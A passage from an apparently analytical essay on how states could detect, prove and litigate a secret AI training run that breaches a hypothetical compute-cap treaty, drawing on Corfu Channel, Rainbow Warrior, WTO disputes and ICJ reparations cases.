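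The finished model is evidence too, if State A can get a copy. By a common approximation, training a standard language model takes six operations for each parameter, per token (a small piece of text). Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would therefore have taken about 10^26 operations. State A could count the parameters in its copy, but it would still need the training logs or a witness to establish the number of tokens.

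None of the physical traces shows what the chips were doing. A data centre running a model for customers all day can look much like one that is training a model. Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power draw may distinguish the two, but not precisely enough to determine compliance on their own. State B's natural defence is therefore to admit that the data centre exists but deny that the training run took place.

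### How a run could escape notice

The traces fade quickly as sites get smaller. The descriptions below follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the training times follow from the calculation above.

| Chips at one site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | About 290 days | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is unusual |
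| 1,000 | 1 MW | About 8 years | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | About 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One small site is too slow to matter, but many working together might be fast enough. The company could spread its 30,000 chips over ten buildings of 3 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier for satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Four is a tiny sample, and the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

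Training across distant sites is harder than training in one building, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a given limit becomes harder to enforce as hardware improves and as training methods need less communication. They do not estimate how fast either trend is moving.

If more efficient training lets developers build the same model with a tenth of the computation, State B's company needs only 10^25 FLOP and no longer breaks the cap. The parties could lower the cap to 10^24 FLOP to keep up, but 300 chips, which would fit in a few containers, could do that much computation in 96 days.

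State B could also hide a large site underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the invented run, though they think 100,000 would be hard to hide. Chip sales offer a rough check. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained. The company's 30,000 chips would be three per cent of those.

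They therefore regard finding hidden chips as the weakest part of any verification system. Finding them matters most when a treaty begins, because chips sold earlier may already be hidden. The parties could track new chips from the factory, since a few firms make nearly all advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check each other's large-scale AI work without exposing commercial and military secrets. Their working paper, from the research organisation RAND, had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers activity on thousands of chips over several months, which fits the invented run. The paper describes six largely separate layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

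| Layer | What it would supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Possible hidden flaws or untrusted suppliers; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of total computation, to compare with declarations | Wide margins of error; may need one sensor per chip |
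| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, including contradictions | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepts and hacked files | Other states find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues call only the whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready", though they expect all three layers based on people to need relatively little preparation. They think a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. They treat satellite images as a supplement to these six layers, because a state can build out of satellites' view.

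The layers available soonest would produce testimony, and *Corfu Channel* shows that testimony may not be enough. Kovacic, in effect a whistleblower, answered questions in court for days, but he failed to prove Britain's case because he had seen only the loading. A technician who saw 30,000 chips arrive at a data centre would be in the same position. State A needs someone who saw the run itself, or several people who each saw a different part of it.

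Evidence from the technical layers would also be difficult to use in court. To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would let the checking equipment release very little information, perhaps only whether a test was passed or failed. That may satisfy governments that helped design the equipment, but judges will want to know how it reached the result, and State B will say it was faulty. The parties would do better to agree in the treaty on what such a result proves.

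### Telling a company's breach from a government's

Proving that the run took place does not show whether State B's government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to find out, because a government can normally discover a violation on its own territory sooner than a foreign inspector can. If State B's government promptly reports the company, the company probably acted alone. If the government stays silent and an inspector finds the run later, that suggests the government was complicit.

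The court reasoned similarly about Albania, which had also failed to give notice of something it was well placed to see. But a government with poor monitoring may be silent because it knows nothing, and one that ordered the run could shift the blame to the company by reporting it once discovery looked likely. Silence is better evidence if State A can also show that the government received the information, for example through the grid operator or an import licence.

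A reporting duty can also spare State A from having to meet the tests for attributing the company's conduct to State B. If the treaty requires each party to report violations that it knows of or should have detected, a failure to report is itself a breach by the government.

### Why one alarm is not enough

Every detection method sometimes flags a lawful data centre. Cryptocurrency mines, for instance, use a lot of power at a steady rate, much as AI clusters do, and Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 of them in the United States alone. When violations are rare, even a good method produces more false alarms than true ones.

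These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the parties make 10,000 checks on large data centres over several years, and 2 per cent of the sites, or 200, are breaking the cap. The method detects 80 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of lawful sites.

- It flags 160 of the 200 violators.
- It also flags 490 of the 9,800 lawful sites.
- Only 160 of the 650 alarms are correct, or about 25 per cent.

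If State A went to court on one such alarm, it would probably be accusing an innocent state. If a second method, equally accurate and fully independent of the first, examined the 650 flagged sites, it would confirm 128 of the violators and wrongly flag about 25 of the lawful sites. A site flagged by both methods would then have about an 84 per cent chance of being a violator. A third independent alarm would raise that chance to nearly 99 per cent.

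The court has never expressed its standards of proof as percentages. An 84 per cent chance of a breach would clearly satisfy a balance of probabilities, but a judge who wants fully conclusive evidence could reasonably refuse to find State B responsible when there is a 16 per cent chance that it did nothing wrong.

The improvement depends on the two methods making different mistakes. A cryptocurrency mine may look like an AI cluster in both a thermal image and a power reading. If the second method wrongly flagged half of the 490 lawful sites that the first had wrongly flagged, the figure after two alarms would be only about 34 per cent. It therefore helps to combine different kinds of layers. An employee's report is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a power reading, unless the employee came forward only after hearing about the reading.

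### Proof takes longer than copying

The mines in the Corfu Channel exploded in October 1946, and the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible only two and a half years later, in April 1949. Bosnia waited almost fourteen years for its judgment against Serbia, although arguments about jurisdiction caused much of that delay. The court can order interim measures within weeks on much weaker evidence, but it does not decide at that stage whether a breach occurred.

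The hypothetical training run would be over in 96 days. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which someone could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If the company published the model, or a thief took it, copies could be in dozens of countries before State B had answered State A's first note.

Delay also weakens the evidence. The company can delete its logs, set the chips to ordinary work and move its staff to other projects, and a satellite picture taken a year later will show a busy, legal data centre. Once Britain had swept up and examined the mines, Albania could no longer remove that evidence. State A will have no comparable evidence unless it, or an inspector with a right of access, secures the records during the run or very soon afterwards.

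## Why states seldom bring claims against each other

State A may decide not to bring a claim even if it has good evidence and a court that will hear the case. Governments have let serious injuries and plain breaches pass without invoking another state's responsibility. This is a little less common than the public record suggests, because some claims begin and end in confidential notes, but several cases in which states made no claim are well known.

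### Chernobyl, Covid-19 and Soviet anthrax

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments across Europe banned milk and vegetables, and Britain restricted sales of sheep from some farms until 2012. None of them brought a claim against the Soviet Union, though Britain reserved the right to. Canada had brought one a few years earlier over a crashed Soviet satellite.

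The injured states had an arguable case under the customary rule on cross-border harm. Malone, in *The Chernobyl Accident*, notes that most people regarded this type of reactor as outmoded and that other countries had largely abandoned it, which would have supported an accusation of carelessness. Lawyers usually give several reasons for the silence:

- The Soviet Union had joined none of the treaties on nuclear liability and did not accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.
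- The precise course of the accident remained unknown for months.
- Much of the loss came from precautions that each government had chosen for itself, so the Soviet Union could have blamed the precautions for it.
- Several injured states ran reactors of their own, and any standard of care they established against Moscow would have applied to them after their next accident.

Within five months, governments had instead agreed two treaties, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the states that suffer them.

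No state has brought an international case against China over Covid-19. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency, and critics accuse China of withholding information in the first weeks. The WHO's constitution sends unsettled disputes about its interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice, so a claimant could at least have argued that the court had jurisdiction. The US state of Missouri brought the best-known lawsuit in a US federal court and won about $24 billion by default in March 2025.

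Even a step milder than a legal claim can provoke retaliation, as Australia found in 2020. In April it called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the pandemic. In May China put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, and it later put duties on wine. China said it was only acting against unfairly cheap imports, but few people in Australia believed that. Australia never brought a claim against China over the pandemic, but it did bring claims at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over both sets of duties.

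The history of biological weapons offers a closer parallel to the secret training run. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a huge weapons programme that plainly breached the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain and the United States raised the programme privately with Soviet officials in 1990, when they also wanted Soviet cooperation on German reunification and arms reductions. Neither filed a formal complaint with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

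Russia made the first formal complaint to the UN Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention in October 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the inquiry Russia wanted. Any party to the convention can also call a consultative meeting, but until 2022 only Cuba had done so, in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. The meeting reached no conclusion.

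### More human rights cases, mostly between enemies

Since 1969, the main United Nations treaty against racial discrimination has let any party file a complaint against any other. No government used this procedure, or the similar ones in other UN human rights treaties, until 2018. That spring, Qatar filed complaints against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Palestine filed one against Israel.

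States have since taken more human rights disputes to the International Court of Justice as well. Besides The Gambia's case against Myanmar, Armenia and Azerbaijan sued each other in 2021, Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria over torture in 2023, and South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention later that year.

This increase is a weaker guide to ordinary relations between governments than it appears, because few governments have sued a friendly one. Qatar's neighbours had already closed their borders to it, and Armenia and Azerbaijan had just fought a war, so a lawsuit could hardly make relations worse. Qatar suspended its two complaints in 2021, after the governments had made peace.

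Compulsory jurisdiction is not enough to make states bring claims often. Every member of the Council of Europe accepts that any other member may take it to the European Court of Human Rights. Governments have brought only a few dozen such cases since the 1950s, while individuals send the court tens of thousands of applications a year.

### Cyber attacks: blame without a legal claim

Governments do accuse each other of cyber attacks. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the number of states publicly naming alleged perpetrators rose in 2025. But most accusers avoid legal language altogether.

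Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, found that states were not invoking international law when they complained about each other's cyber operations. The accused states denied the charge or declined to comment, and did not change their behaviour. Kristen Eichensehr gave examples from 2020 in her review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Canada, Britain and the United States warned that Russian intelligence services were targeting research on Covid-19 vaccines, and American prosecutors indicted hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

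A government can respond forcefully to an attack without making a claim against another state, as an earlier American case shows. From late 2011, floods of junk traffic knocked the websites of large American banks offline. In 2016 prosecutors indicted seven Iranians over the attacks, all of whom worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and accused one of them of also breaking into the controls of a small dam in New York State. The attorney general promised that the United States would not let any individual, group or nation sabotage its financial institutions. But the charges were brought under American criminal law, and the government did not claim that Iran had broken an international obligation.

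Some governments do not even name a culprit. In August 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it had stopped a cyber campaign against its aviation, energy and education sectors, the third it had made public that year, but did not say who was responsible. According to an opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the omission was deliberate, because naming a state raises legal problems and requires proof that is hard to get. The British defence institute RUSI has set up a group of experts, described in its *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South*, that has begun to study when governments outside the West name attackers and when they avoid it.

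Finnemore and Hollis suggest that the missing legal arguments make the law look weak, or even irrelevant. The same evidence also fits another explanation, which is that a government may keep quiet about a rule because it takes the rule seriously enough to expect others to use it.

### Hundreds of trade disputes

States bring disputes to the WTO far more often than to the International Court of Justice, although the WTO hears only trade disputes and the court can hear disputes on any subject. The Washington International Trade Association (WITA, 2026) counts 631 requests for consultations, the formal start of a WTO dispute, from 1995 to the end of 2024, or about 21 a year. The court opened 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025, or fewer than three a year, and that total includes requests for advisory opinions.

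The large powers are regular defendants there. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 327 disputes against four of them up to September 2025: 165 against the United States, 98 against the European Union, 53 against China and 11 against Russia. The United States and the European Union brought roughly two-thirds of the disputes against China. Being sued did not stop these defendants from bringing disputes themselves.

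Jurisdiction is part of the explanation. WTO members accept the dispute procedure when they join, and a panel of judges forms unless every member, including the complainant, agrees otherwise. But the European human rights system also has compulsory jurisdiction, and states still seldom bring claims against each other there, so something else must matter too.

A state that brings a trade claim usually has the backing of a company. Comerma explains that governments tend to file when the businesses harmed by a measure are concentrated enough to organise, and when the government has legal expertise and the power to retaliate. The affected companies know what they are losing and often help pay for the lawyers. Evidence is also easier to get, because tariffs and subsidies are normally set out in published laws.

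The stakes in a trade dispute are also limited. A state that loses must change the measure, but it normally owes nothing for harm done before the ruling. If it keeps the measure, the winner may suspend trade benefits worth about as much as those it is losing. A government can therefore estimate, before it files, the most it could lose if the other state brought a claim in return. After thirty years of such disputes, filing a new one is not an especially hostile act.

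States filed far fewer WTO disputes once rulings became easier to escape. Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States blocked appointments. A losing state can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, and WITA counts 31 such appeals. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records nine new disputes in 2021 and eight in 2022, far below the long-run average. Trade tensions and the pandemic may explain some of the fall. Some members have since agreed a substitute appeal procedure among themselves. Filings have also risen, though *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, describes the rise as only "a bit of an increase".

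In December 2022 China brought a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips, a dispute close to frontier AI. The United States answered that the WTO was not the proper forum for national security questions, and no ruling has followed. A claim over a compute cap would meet the same objection, so the cap's parties would probably behave more like parties to an arms control treaty than like trading partners.

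### What a government has to lose

A state that sues another may soon face a claim in return. In June 2021 Australia filed its WTO complaint over wine, and two days later China filed one over Australian duties on wind towers, railway wheels and steel sinks. In September 2021 Armenia sued Azerbaijan at the International Court of Justice, and Azerbaijan sued Armenia a week later. As the wine case shows, the second claim need not be about the same conduct, so a state with a perfect record on AI could still be sued over something else.

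A state that brings a claim also risks setting a precedent that every other state, not just its opponent, can use against it. In 2015 intruders copied background records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. As Kurosaki recounts, American officials suspected China, yet a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". American agencies do similar work abroad. If the United States had called the intrusion unlawful, other governments could have cited that position against it after the next American operation.

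Frontier AI gives states more to lose from that position. Kurosaki points out that copying a model's weights (its parameters) leaves the original working normally. The theft therefore causes none of the damage that many Western governments require before they call an intrusion a violation of sovereignty. In January 2025 the United States put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models on national security grounds, though it withdrew the rule that May. If a foreign state now stole such weights, the United States would have no clear legal basis for a claim, because it has avoided saying whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace.

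Kurosaki thinks customary law is already moving towards a stricter rule. The African Union, in a common position representing 55 states, treats any unauthorised access by one state to another's computer infrastructure as unlawful. Most of these states are targets more often than attackers, so they give up little by taking this position.

Alliances and trade discourage claims even where the law is clear. Reports in 2013 that the National Security Agency had monitored Angela Merkel's phone caused outrage in Germany, but Germany made no claim in any court. Instead, it joined Brazil in sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution on privacy that named no offender. Germany relied on American intelligence, and its own foreign intelligence service later turned out to have spied on friendly governments.

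The need to protect intelligence sources also discourages claims, because a state that reveals its evidence to prove a breach may lose the source it would need to detect the next one.

Governments can also respond with sanctions, indictments or the expulsion of diplomats. These measures do not normally require proof that another state broke international law, and a government can drop them whenever it likes. Kurosaki accepts that they harm the attacker, but objects that they come too late to protect the stolen asset. He adds that any collective response beyond these measures would need a joint finding of a breach, which allies never make when they act separately, each under its own law.

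Finally, a government may free-ride, hoping that another state will bring the claim. The Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea in 2013 and won in 2016. Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia sent observers to the hearings, and Indonesia later cited the award in its own correspondence about China's claims without having paid for the case or faced Beijing's anger over it. Comerma describes the same problem at the WTO, where a successful case helps every exporter but only the states that take part pay for it, so many governments with a clear interest stay out.

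### An illustrative model of the decision

The following model is illustrative, and no government is known to use it. A state claims when

*pV* > *C* + *rL*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the claim changes the other state's conduct;
- *V* is the value of that change to the claimant, beyond what sanctions or quiet diplomacy would achieve;
- *C* is the diplomatic cost, including lost trade, an offended ally or an exposed source;
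- *r* is the chance of a return claim, whether from the opponent or from another state relying on the precedent;
- *L* is what the return claim would cost.

Suppose State A values an end to State B's oversized training runs at 100 points. It thinks a claim has a 30 per cent chance of achieving this, so the expected gain is 30 points. The harm to diplomatic relations is 10 points. State A's own record is good, and it sees a 50 per cent chance of a return claim. It would lose 30 points from that claim, so the expected loss is 15. The total expected loss is 25 points, which is less than the expected gain, so State A brings the claim.

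Now suppose State A also has a few data centres that it does not want to discuss. The chance of a return claim rises to 80 per cent and the loss it would cause rises to 40, so the expected loss from a return claim is 32 and the total expected loss from bringing a claim is 42. State A does not bring a claim, though State B's breach and the evidence for it are unchanged. In this model, parties that commit minor breaches have reason to tolerate major breaches by others.

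The possibility of free-riding lowers the expected gain from claiming. If State A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that another party will claim anyway, its own claim makes a difference only in the remaining 40 per cent of cases. Its expected gain then falls from 30 to 12, which is less than even the lower cost of 25.

A standard result in game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows what may happen when many states reason this way. Suppose *n* identical states would each gain 30 if any one of them claimed, and claiming costs 10. The states decide separately, and each stays silent with the same probability, *s*. In equilibrium each is indifferent between claiming and waiting:

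- A state that claims gets 30 − 10 = 20 for certain.
- A state that waits gets 30 × (1 − *s*^(*n*−1)), because it gains unless all the others stay silent too.
- Setting the two equal gives *s*^(*n*−1) = 1/3.
- The chance that nobody claims is *s*^*n*, or (1/3)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

In the model, the chance that no state sues is about 11 per cent with two states, 25 per cent with five and 31 per cent with twenty. A treaty that lets every party sue could therefore make a lawsuit less likely. But governments can agree on who will file, so the model probably overstates this risk.

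### The United States, China and a middle power

In the next table, each claimant again values success at 100. The other figures are guesses, chosen to show how the reasons for not bringing a claim differ.

| Claim | *p* | Expected gain (*pV*) | *C* | *r* | *L* | Total cost (*C* + *rL*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against China | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 50 | 60 |
| China against the United States | 0.10 | 10 | 15 | 0.8 | 40 | 47 |
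| Middle power, alone, against either | 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 21 |
| The same middle power with twenty partners | 0.30 | 30 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 |

For the United States, most of the downside of bringing a claim is the risk of a return claim. It is probably the state most likely to detect a Chinese breach, but it is also home to many of the leading developers. If it argued that China had supervised a laboratory too loosely, it would be proposing a standard for its own companies, and Australia might then apply that standard to the Medicare breach. At these figures, a claim would need a better than 60 per cent chance of success, which is hard to imagine against a state that can refuse the court's jurisdiction and veto a Security Council resolution.

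China's position is similar. It has never brought a case at the International Court of Justice, and it rejected the South China Sea award as void. It also denies the intrusions other governments attribute to it, so a claim about American hacking would invite those governments to publish their evidence. But China sues fairly often at the WTO, which suggests that it objects mainly to litigation whose consequences it cannot limit.

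A middle power without frontier developers, such as Australia, has little to fear from a return claim about AI. Removing that risk would lower its cost of bringing a claim only from 21 to 20. Such a state hesitates because it would probably fail alone, and because it may depend on the defendant for defence, trade or the AI systems that its hospitals and ministries use. This may help explain why Australia directed its complaints about the Medicare breach at OpenAI.

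A treaty article that limited return claims might therefore lead a large power to sue, but it would do almost nothing for a middle power such as Australia, which would gain far more from partners. Twenty governments that file together are harder to ignore, and the defendant would do itself serious harm by punishing them all. However, *C* drops from 20 to 5 only if the partners stay together. A defendant with a large market could offer a few of them better terms and leave the rest open to retaliation.

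### Small states that sued anyway

Even so, small states have brought some of the most important cases in international law. Nicaragua sued the United States, the Philippines took China to arbitration, the Marshall Islands sued nuclear powers, and The Gambia sued Myanmar. These cases contradict the simple theory that weak states stay silent.

The model explains some of these cases quite well. When Nicaragua filed in 1984, the United States was already arming the contras and had helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours, so Nicaragua had little goodwill left to lose. In 1991, a new Nicaraguan government that wanted American aid dropped the demand for compensation. The Gambia had few ties to Myanmar that a case could damage, and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation helped to pay for the case.

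The other cases fit the model less well. The Marshall Islands can hardly have expected nine governments to give up their weapons, and China has not left the waters that the Philippines won in 2016. These claimants seem to have wanted something that *pV* does not include, such as a public record, an authoritative statement of the law or support from voters at home. The model could add this as a separate benefit that does not depend on how the defendant responds. Individuals matter too, and a calculation of national gains and losses would not have predicted the role of The Gambia's justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou. He had worked for years at the tribunal on the Rwandan genocide, and he pressed for the case after meeting Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh.

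A small state that brings a claim may be punished for it, possibly by the defendant's ally. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to American aid to South Africa, citing its genocide case against Israel as one of his reasons.

A small state that sued over a secret training run would also need a kind of evidence that earlier small claimants did not. Nicaragua could show the court its damaged harbours, and The Gambia could rely on United Nations investigators who had interviewed hundreds of refugees. Only a few governments have the satellites and informants to find 30,000 hidden chips, and most of them have AI programmes or powerful allies to protect. One of them might quietly pass its evidence to a small state that has little to fear from a return claim. The small state would then depend on that government to answer the judges' questions about where the evidence came from.

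## What a claim can obtain, and what it cannot undo

Suppose State A sues, proves the secret training run and wins. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, State B must stop the breach if it is still going on and make full reparation for the injury it caused. Reparation can be restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation, or satisfaction (acknowledging the wrong, for example by an apology). In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice said that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the unlawful act. That is hard to do with a trained model, because anyone who has a copy can keep using it.

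### Stopping the run

An order to stop is most useful while the run is under way. If State B halted the company on day 40 of the 96, training would already have used about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the cap. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the company could resume the run elsewhere from a saved copy. State A should therefore ask for control of the saved copies as well as an end to the run.

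Once the training run is over, there may be nothing left to stop. New Zealand had this problem after French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in July 1985, killing a photographer, Fernando Pereira. New Zealand caught and jailed two of the agents. A year later the United Nations secretary-general, whom both governments had accepted as arbitrator, ruled that France should apologise and pay $7 million, and that the two agents should spend three years at a French base on the Pacific atoll of Hao. France took both home early, the second in May 1988.

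New Zealand went back to arbitration and won in 1990, but the tribunal would not order France to return the agents, because the three-year term had expired. A tribunal can order a state to stop a breach only if the breach is continuing and the obligation is still in force.

A cap that only forbids training has the same weakness, since the breach arguably ends with the training run. If the treaty also forbids parties from keeping, using or transferring a model trained above the cap, State B remains in breach as long as it holds the model, and State A can still demand that it stop.

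State A can also ask for guarantees that State B will not repeat the breach, but the Articles require these only where the circumstances call for them. The International Court of Justice normally presumes that a state will not repeat conduct the court has declared unlawful. That presumption is hard to justify for a government that has hidden a training run. State A would want inspectors and a register of chips as guarantees, but State B would probably offer a new statute.

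### Deleting the model

Restitution would mean deleting the model. The court ordered something similar in 2002, when it told Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister and to inform the authorities to whom Belgium had circulated it. The court could likewise order State B to delete its own copies and tell every known recipient that the model was unlawful.

Restitution is not due where it is materially impossible, or where its burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Deleting a file takes little effort, so State B could hardly rely on the second exception. The first would apply to copies that State B cannot reach. State A would also struggle to check that the deletion was complete, because a two-terabyte file fits on a single disk that is easy to hide. Even complete deletion would not erase what the staff had learned,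 or any smaller models that the company had trained on the large model's output.

Deletion would still be worth demanding. A large model needs many chips to run at scale, so State A could watch the few places with enough chips to run a hidden copy that way.

### What courts have awarded

Compensation covers damage that a court can value in money. The amounts and delays have varied enormously.

| Case | Time to the award | Claimed | Awarded |
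|---|---|---|---|
| *Rainbow Warrior* | 1 year from the sinking | $9 million | $7 million |
| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua | Over 7 years from filing | $6.7 million | $378,890.59 |
| Congo v. Uganda | Over 22 years from filing | More than $11 billion | $325 million |

New Zealand was in an unusually good position. France had admitted responsibility and wanted its agents back, so both governments had reasons to settle quickly. State A would have no comparable leverage unless State B depended on it for something.

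The second case arose from the strip of border land where Nicaragua had sent troops and dug channels through a protected wetland. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrong and the injury. Costa Rica valued the environmental damage at $2.9 million, counting timber, air quality, biodiversity and other benefits over 50 years. Nicaragua valued it at no more than $34,987, based on what Costa Rica pays its own landowners to protect habitat. The court adopted neither method and made an overall assessment. JURIST's *UN court* (2018) gives the main items of compensation as $120,000 for lost environmental goods and services and $236,032 for Costa Rica's expenses.

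The court awarded Costa Rica the cost of some surveillance flights and part of its spending on satellite pictures. It awarded nothing for officials' ordinary salaries, or for two pictures whose invoices did not show the area photographed. State A would also have spent money watching State B's data centre, so it should keep separate accounts for that monitoring.

In 2005, the court held that Uganda had unlawfully occupied the Congo's Ituri province and supported rebel groups. Talks about reparations failed, and the Congo returned to the court in 2015. It alleged 180,000 civilian deaths, but the judges found evidence for only 10,000 to 15,000, according to TRT World's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DRC $325M in war damages*. They awarded lump sums of $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources.

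In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, Ori Pomson objects that the court did not explain how it reached these sums or what value it put on a life. The objection is fair, but precise sums would have required evidence that nobody had, and a state harmed by an AI system might prefer an unexplained award to none.

### What State A could recover

If the model has hurt nobody, State A could claim little beyond its monitoring costs. It might argue that State B's unlawful lead in AI had damaged State A's economy. The Congo made a similar claim against Uganda for damage to its whole economy and lost, because it had not shown a direct enough link between that damage and Uganda's acts.

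The court also cannot add a punitive sum. The run took about 69 million chip-hours, which would have cost the company about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A bill for satellite pictures would not deter anyone from spending that much. The parties could set penalties in the treaty instead.

If the model later disabled State A's hospitals, the damage would be large and fairly easy to value, but State B would dispute the cause. It could argue that a model trained within the cap might have done the same thing, that an independent criminal might have given the instructions, and that the hospitals might have neglected their security. The Congo ruling helps State A answer some of these arguments, since the court held that other causes acting at the same time do not in themselves excuse the wrongdoer. State A would still have to connect the attack to the excess training.

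The precedent for State A's weaker claim, that State B failed to stop the company, is less favorable. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because the court could not be sufficiently certain that action by Serbia would have prevented it. In Ituri, by contrast, the court made Uganda prove that its failures had not caused particular injuries, because Uganda had a special duty of vigilance as an occupying power. State A could not count on the same treatment for a failure to regulate, but an AI treaty could expressly place the burden of proof on State B.

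States have paid more reliably than the delays might suggest. Nicaragua paid in full on 8 March 2018, five weeks after the judgment, according to ESCR-Net. The International Court of Justice (2022) ordered Uganda to pay five yearly instalments of $65 million, with 6 per cent interest on late payments. Uganda called the judgment "unfair and wrong" (TRT World, *Uganda calls ICJ ruling awarding DR Congo reparations 'unfair and wrong'*), but it had paid $260 million by September 2026, according to the Congolese justice ministry's figure in allAfrica's *Une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026). Albania, by comparison, settled its debt from the *Corfu Channel* case only in the 1990s.

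Even then, the money may not reach those who suffered. *The scandal of victims’ funds in DRC* (2026) reports accusations of massive embezzlement at the Congolese fund that receives Uganda's payments.

### An apology or a declaration

If nobody has suffered measurable loss, State A may get only a declaration that State B broke the treaty. The court decided that such a declaration was enough to remedy the non-material harm from Nicaragua's incursion. In the second *Rainbow Warrior* case, the tribunal publicly condemned France's breaches and recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations.

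A declaration is more useful than an apology if other governments are still undecided. Companies and allies that supplied State B while it denied the accusation would have to justify continuing to supply it after a court had rejected the denial. State B could no longer tell its legislature that the accusation was just rivalry.

### Orders while the case is pending

State A can ask the International Court of Justice to order that the run stop while the case is pending. Such orders, called provisional measures, protect the parties' rights until judgment. To obtain them, State A must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are at least plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The court settled in *LaGrand* (2001) that provisional measures are binding.

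The following orders are well-known examples, not a representative sample.

| Case | Days from request to order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany v. United States, 1999 (*LaGrand*) | 1 | Arizona executed the German prisoner anyway |
| Ukraine v. Russia, 2022 | 18 | Russia continued its invasion |
| Timor-Leste v. Australia, 2014 | 76 | Australia kept the seized documents sealed and later returned them |
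| Cambodia v. Thailand, 2011 | 81 | Both withdrew their troops from the disputed area, a year later |
| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, 2011 | 110 | Nicaragua dug two more channels |

States seem more willing to comply when an order requires little of them. The Australian case is the most encouraging for AI, because the order covered electronic data and any copies as well as papers. State B might accept an order to preserve the training logs and seal the saved copies of the model, even if it refused to stop training.

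The court's slowness is a serious problem, though. At the pace of the Costa Rican case, the order would arrive two weeks after a 96-day run finished, even if State A filed on the first day. In the meantime, the court's president can ask the parties to act in a way that allows any order to still have an effect, but that request is not a provisional measure.

### What State A may do for itself

If no court can act in time, State A can pressure State B directly. The mildest form is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. Withholding advanced chips is also retorsion if State A never promised to sell them.

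Countermeasures go further, because they would be unlawful without the earlier wrong. The International Law Commission (2001) describes them as a means of inducing a state to comply, and not as punishment. State A would have to meet these conditions:

- State B has actually committed a breach. If State A is mistaken, it becomes the wrongdoer, however sincere its belief.
- State A has demanded compliance, announced the measure and offered to negotiate. It may act before giving notice if it must do so urgently, for example to freeze assets that State B could move within hours.
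- The measure suspends only duties owed to State B and, as far as possible, allows State A to resume them later.
- The measure is proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
- State A does not use force, infringe fundamental human rights, violate diplomatic inviolability or ignore an agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

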